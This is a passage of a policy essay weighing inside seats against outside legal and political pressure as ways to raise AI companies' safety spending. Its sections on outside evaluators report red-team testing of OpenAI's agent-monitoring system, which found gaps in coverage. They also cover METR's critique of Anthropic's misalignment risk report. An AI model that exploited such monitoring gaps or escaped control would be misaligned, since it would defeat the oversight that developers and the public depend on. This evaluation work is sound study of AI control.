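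In November, just before Anthropic's listing, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A modest version of that test came eleven days after the shares began trading, when Anthropic postponed a training run and moved staff to safety work. No public evidence connects the trust to that decision. Amodei announced it, and ordinary shareholders couldn't have voted the founders out over it.

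Without the trust, the same founders could have elected all seven directors, and they would probably have made the same choice. The trust will matter more if the founders leave or come to care less about safety. Under the plans KSL describes for that time, the founders' special stock will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms. Until then, the trust is weak evidence that the company will spend more on safety than the founders want.

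### Outside evaluators in 2026

Embedded evaluators have less formal power than any of these boards, since they can only observe and report. OpenAI named its four groups only in November, so by early December they had barely started. The best evidence so far comes from two pieces of work METR published in October.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing whether the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents would catch one that misbehaved. They found gaps in its coverage. The researchers had deep access to the company, but their stay was much shorter than the lasting presence Amodei had in mind when he called for embedded evaluators.

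OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Of the changes that followed someone getting a seat, this is the most likely to have cost a lot of money. OpenAI hasn't published the value of the additional work it monitors, but at its monitoring rate of about 20%, covering a hypothetical $500 million more work a year would cost about $100 million a year, more than three times the whole 2017 grant.

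The evaluators don't deserve all the credit for OpenAI's improved monitoring. They examined the system as it stood in late July, and the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI a strong reason to improve it that summer. OpenAI announced its wider system in September, before METR published. I would guess that the break-in made executives willing to spend money on monitoring and that the testing helped them decide what to fund. The public also learned about the gaps from the evaluators' report, and might not have learned about them from OpenAI's own account.

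METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR agreed, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

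Access changed what METR believed, and publication let everyone else learn its conclusion without seeing the confidential examples. This told readers more than Anthropic's report alone, which gave the company's conclusion but not how much it depended on the limits of the models. The reassurance is also temporary, because the models will become more capable.

Anthropic moved staff to safety work about six weeks after the review. METR's criticism may have contributed, but so may Anthropic's own security incidents and the wider alarm over how fast AI was advancing. A company could show what its evaluators had achieved by publishing each recommendation, its response and any extra staff or compute it provided. That would also help the evaluators, who otherwise can't tell whether anyone acted on their advice.

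Admitting evaluators is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size. Giving ten of them $1 million each would cost about 0.05% of its yearly research spending at the early 2026 rate, though acting on their findings could cost far more.

### Outsiders in industry forums

The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found in 2016, brings companies together with researchers and campaign groups. Its founders gave outsiders half the seats on its board. But the board ran only the partnership and had no authority over what member companies built or spent.

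Access Now, an organisation that defends human rights online, belonged to the partnership for about a year before resigning in October 2020. When it joined, it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for AI's harms to human rights. It wanted companies to assess their products' effects on human rights and to accept firm limits on some uses of AI. It also wanted a complete ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance.

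In its resignation letter, Access Now was friendly about the people involved and said it had learned from the discussions. But it saw a shrinking role for groups like itself and found no sign that the partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". It said companies still didn't consult such groups systematically, and the members disagreed so much that their joint publications were of little use to an organisation with strong views. VentureBeat (2020) reports that Access Now thought the partnership was unlikely ever to support a ban on facial recognition.

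This is only one member's judgement, and Access Now was asking for a lot. A group that wanted companies to publish the error rates of their facial recognition systems might have got further than one that wanted them to stop selling the systems. Access Now also wasn't asking companies to spend more on safety, so its experience is better evidence of how much influence members have over products and policies than over budgets.

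Three members of the partnership did change course on facial recognition that year, though the partnership doesn't seem to have been the cause. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily. They would very likely have done the same if Access Now had never joined the partnership.

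Outside groups have even less formal power in the Frontier Model Forum. When the founders announced it in 2023, they said an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds would help guide its priorities, but only the member companies have votes on the Forum's own board.

A vote in the Forum wouldn't be worth much to an advocate of more safety spending, because the Forum doesn't set its members' budgets. The vote could help decide which tests the Forum recommends or what the new technical committee for the White House Accord counts as a critical area. If the planned Standards Authority does certify auditors, a vote there would be more valuable, since it could affect how closely auditors look at safety budgets.

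## When does a seat give more leverage than pressure from outside?

Advocates who want AI companies to spend more on safety can seek a role inside them, or they can try to influence the voters, courts and legislatures that the companies have to answer to. Which works better depends largely on what a company expects to happen if it refuses their requests.

### Three views of what moves a company

In 2017, Open Philanthropy paid for a close relationship with OpenAI, on the view that insiders influence companies most. Insiders hear about a decision before the company makes it, and the company needs their work. A recent case supports this view. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and aimed to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and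 Irwin, 2026) reports that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation because of a backlash from OpenAI's staff, who had no vote on how he used his money. But press coverage reportedly helped set off the backlash, so outsiders deserve some of the credit.

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, thinks seats mainly serve the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that monitors inside a company don't work unless a government backs them, because the company ends up controlling them.

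Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who have studied whether factories keep promises to police themselves, think pressure from inside and outside depend on each other. Their 2010 paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, concludes that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Joseph Rees thought much the same about nuclear operators, whose own inspectors relied on the threat of a federal shutdown.

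### What happens if the talks fail?

Bargaining theory gives a reason to take the third view seriously. Each side in a negotiation compares an offer with what it would get if the talks failed, so an advocate's influence depends heavily on what happens outside the negotiation.

Suppose a company spends 6% of its research budget on safety. If talks with advocates fail, the advocates will campaign for a law that would raise this to 16% and has a 30% chance of passing. Each side considers its campaign costs equivalent to 1 percentage point of the budget. The company then expects to lose 3 points to the law and 1 to the campaign, so it would concede up to 4 points to avoid them. The advocates expect to gain 3 points and lose 1, so they would refuse anything below 2. In the standard solution, which John Nash published in 1950, the two sides split the savings from avoiding a campaign equally, so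 the company concedes 3 points. At Anthropic's spending rate in early 2026, that would be about $585 million a year.

| Chance of the law | Least the advocates would accept | Most the company would concede | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No credible threat | 0 points | 0 points |
| 20% | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points |
| 30% | 2 points | 4 points | 3 points |
| 60% | 5 points | 7 points | 6 points |

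At 5%, the advocates would gain only half a point on average from a campaign and lose a full point by running it. The company knows they won't run one, so it concedes nothing.

A good negotiator can only get a better deal within the range. When the chance of a law is 30%, the best deal is 2 points better than the worst. When the chance is 60%, even the worst deal is better than the best one at 30%. An advocate might therefore do more good by making a bill more likely to pass than by negotiating well.

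Taking the seat can also weaken the threat of a law. Suppose an advocate gets one point more than the even split, but legislators relax and the chance of a law falls from 30% to 20%. The company still concedes only 3 points.

This is a model of conflict, so it doesn't cover cases like the Finnish advisory councils, where an insider may only have to tell managers something they didn't know.

### Does the threat of law make self-regulation real?

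*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model of polluting companies that is close to the example above. The companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to pay the costs of organising to fight for a stricter law. Because the companies move first, they clean up just enough that a fight isn't worthwhile, which in the example would be about 2 points rather than 3.

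When it becomes easier for consumers to organise, companies have to offer more, up to a point. If it becomes so easy that consumers will fight for legislation whatever companies offer, companies may stop making voluntary offers. Companies also offer less when they can't coordinate, since each wants its rivals to make the concessions that prevent legislation. This is an argument for industry forums, as long as outside pressure makes their members fear legislation.

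In the 1998 version, Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that were then unregulated. Factories released 40% less of these chemicals in 1992 than in 1987. If fear of regulation caused the drop, releases should have been lower where environmentalists were better organised. They compared US states, using membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a measure of the threat of regulation.

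The average state had 2.2 members per thousand residents. Each additional member per thousand was associated with a drop in releases per dollar of industrial output equal to about 5% of the average. Pollution might itself affect who joins such groups or where they live, so the economists replaced actual membership with membership predicted from things like education and voting. That works only if education and voting don't affect pollution in some other way, and they might, for instance if states with more graduates also have newer factories. The estimate is narrowly statistically significant, and it is better evidence that the threat matters than of how much.

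A second hint comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut these same 17 chemicals, with no penalty for refusing. Over the next three years, releases of them fell by 42%, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that factories had to report. Companies may have taken the request as a warning that rules would follow. These chemicals may also have been cheaper to cut than the others.

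Short and Toffel followed American factories subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether those that had committed to find and report their own violations did so. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because a manager who volunteers under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Factories with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through.

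The two studies agree only in part. A general fear of regulation seems to get companies to do more, but frequent inspection may work better than a direct threat at making them keep a specific promise. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, quotes Short saying that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". Activists have much less to see in AI, because there is no equivalent of the factories' emissions data.

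### What outside pressure could compel in 2026

The threats facing frontier developers differ greatly in legal force.

| Pressure | What it can compel | Likely effect on safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| California's law, since January 2026 | A published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Small, since companies choose how to carry out the framework |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Some, mainly on monitoring |
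| Illinois's law, from January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | More, if auditors examine staff and compute |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Potentially large, if the probe ends in an order |
| Lawsuits | Damages or an injunction, if the plaintiffs win | Depends on the harm they sue over |
| Political committees | Nothing directly | Depends on what the winners pass |
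| Public resignations | Nothing directly | Depends on how others react |

None of the three state laws sets a minimum for safety spending. New York's 72-hour deadline gives a company some reason to employ people who can investigate an incident on a weekend. But if the deadline runs only from when the company learns of an incident, it will rarely apply to a company that hardly monitors its agents. The Illinois audits are more promising. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes them as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers, though none is due before 2028.

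The Federal Trade Commission can act sooner. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The commission's power over deceptive claims could also help people with seats. If a company publicly says it monitors all its agents, an employee who knows it monitors only half can point out that it must either monitor the rest or correct the statement.

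Lawsuits press AI companies for different and sometimes opposing changes. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. If they win, OpenAI might spend a lot more on protecting children without spending more on keeping control of its agents. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Such an order would go well beyond anything the companies have offered, but the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that laws on unfair business practices allow it. The subscribers' antitrust suit, by contrast, targets the companies for slowing down.

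Political money has moved towards safety faster than most people expected. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. It had spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law, in a congressional primary. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First, a committee that supports safety legislation, gave another $3 million to a group backing Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law. Anthropic backs Public First, so its spending isn't purely outside pressure, and an advocate inside Anthropic may have had some influence on it.

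### The resignation that reached Congress

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

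His seat had almost no formal power, and he got far more attention by leaving it than he could have by staying. But he needed help from people who stayed. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and another colleague, Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic could have dismissed one researcher as an alarmist, but it was hard to dismiss several of its own staff that way.

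Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a human-operated off switch, and Bernie Sanders said he would propose a pause. The following week Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Turning the attention into law was much harder. The House had four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying. Senate negotiators were already divided over how far to go two days after Coxon's post, according to Gold (2026) in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. One recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills and passed none, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Given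 that record, a company would be sensible to put the chance of any particular federal bill passing well below 30%.

The companies reacted faster than Congress did. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after the resignation, but he gave other reasons, chiefly the Hugging Face break-in and the speed of progress, and he may well have been writing the essay already. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) credits both Coxon's post and the chief executives' statements for the surge in public attention, and their effects would be difficult to separate.

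### Karpf's case against letting companies set the pace

Karpf published his objections five days after Amodei's essay. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes the danger worse. But he objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company would drop them if they got in its way. Anthropic wants governments to require everyone to adopt the tests and audits it has already adopted, and it wasn't worried enough to postpone its stock market listing. Karpf would rather see existing regulators do more, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, on how much more aggressive the commission could be.

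Karpf's claim about motives is hard to settle, and the evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, then postponed a training run less than two weeks later. But Karpf is right that a company can revise a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires them to, and asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that an evaluator who has the same skills as the staff and works beside them for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic,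 and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

This is the co-optation objection, and the pay gap makes it serious. So far METR has behaved better than Karpf's argument implies, since it published a sharply critical review of Anthropic's risk report a month later. But that is only one review, and METR may find it harder to be blunt after several years of sharing an office with the people it assesses.

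Karpf compares the arrangement to that between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Securities law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Andersen still approved misleading accounts while earning about $25 million a year from the audit and slightly more from other work for Enron. This supports a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's, that a legal requirement isn't enough by itself if the company chooses and pays whoever checks it. In 2002, Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and banning them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. An auditing firm would also lose a client's audit if one of its staff took a top finance job there without first waiting a year. AI evaluators could work under similar rules, with their salaries paid from a fund that all developers had to contribute to.

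### Lending a company credibility

An advocate's presence may persuade others that a company is careful when it isn't. Hoffman made this objection to Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI, and the cigarette companies' scientific advisers show how much a company can gain from associating with respected people.

There is some evidence that voluntary commitments make outsiders less vigilant. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, an earlier study by Toffel and Short, found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of factories that had promised to police themselves. Those factories had fewer accidental toxic releases afterwards on average, but the evidence of improvement was strong only for factories with clean records, so regulators were probably wrong to relax about the others. The model by Maxwell and colleagues predicts a similar effect in politics, where a voluntary concession makes the public less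 willing to fight for a law and companies more willing to fight against one.

The best reply is that an advocate can limit the endorsement, as Christiano did by declining to endorse OpenAI's safety practices when he joined its Foundation. It would be even better for the advocate to say what result to expect and by when, such as a published safety share within a year. Outsiders could then treat a missed date as bad news about the company, and the advocate's presence would be informative whether or not the company delivered.

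### Confidentiality and exit

Companies can also silence the people they give seats to, sometimes unintentionally. A director or evaluator needs confidential information to be useful, and no company will share it with someone who might publish it. Equity adds a stronger reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

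California's law now protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. An outside adviser or a director can't count on the same protection, so before starting they need to get the right to speak written into their terms. In computer security, researchers who find a flaw commonly give the company 90 days to fix it and then publish their findings, whether or not the company has fixed it. A safety evaluator could agree to the same deadline and leave out details that would help an attacker.

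An insider can also break a silence by resigning, and the possibility of resignation gives their complaints more weight. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument in 1970, but he also noted that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so fewer people remain who will complain. An advocate can resign only once, so it is worthwhile to decide early what would justify resigning, and to tell the company.

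The threat to leave also has to be one the company would mind. Access Now published a critical letter when it left the Partnership on AI, but this had no visible effect on the members. Coxon's departure mattered because other researchers might have followed him, and AI companies can't easily replace researchers.

### Rules written to forestall law

Some industries regulate themselves mainly to keep the government from doing it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this a potentially potent strategy. An advocate who helps write the industry's rules may therefore be helping to prevent better government rules.

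Anthropic's draft federal bill is an example of this in practice. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the confidential text that Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic confirmed that it wrote the draft and called the proposals sensible policies it had promoted since June. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leak put the company on the defensive.

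Under those terms, METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence couldn't rule out misalignment would not have been grounds for blocking anything, because poor evidence of safety isn't an imminent danger. The developers could also pay their own evaluators, as they can under the White House Accord, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. But the bill would create a legal power to stop a release, and neither the Accord nor the planned Standards Authority does that.

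In a model by Maxwell and colleagues, when companies head off a law by acting first, consumers usually end up better off than if they had fought for it. Companies have to offer consumers at least as much as they could expect to gain by fighting, and everybody saves the cost of the fight. The result depends on two assumptions that fit AI badly. The voluntary step has to be irreversible, like a filter built into a factory, whereas a developer can cut its safety budget next quarter. Consumers also have to know what they are getting, and almost nobody outside the companies knows what they spend on safety.

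A forum could meet both conditions by having members sign multi-year contracts and publish audited figures. Without those, an advocate is better off keeping the right to campaign for a law while helping to write the industry's rules.

### When to take the seat

A seat is most likely to raise safety spending under four conditions.

- The holder has a real vote or veto over something that costs money, such as a release date or a cut in the safety share.
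- The holder is free to publish findings after a fixed delay, without the company's permission. For an evaluator, who has no vote, this is most of the power there is.
- The holder can afford to leave, and the company would lose staff, customers or political goodwill if that happened. Someone whose savings are all in the company's shares doesn't meet this condition.
- Legislators or regulators might plausibly act if the company refuses. An advocate can't negotiate for this, but can refuse terms that forbid supporting a bill.

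Few seats will offer all four. Freedom to publish can partly make up for the lack of a vote, because a published finding gives regulators and reporters something to act on. A vote is less useful without freedom to publish, because a lone director can lose every vote without anyone outside finding out. The threat of law is the hardest to do without, and in late 2026 most of it came from the states. If a company is lobbying to override state laws, an advocate inside it should therefore oppose that lobbying first, even if doing so strains the relationship, because the company would have less reason to listen if the lobbying succeeded.
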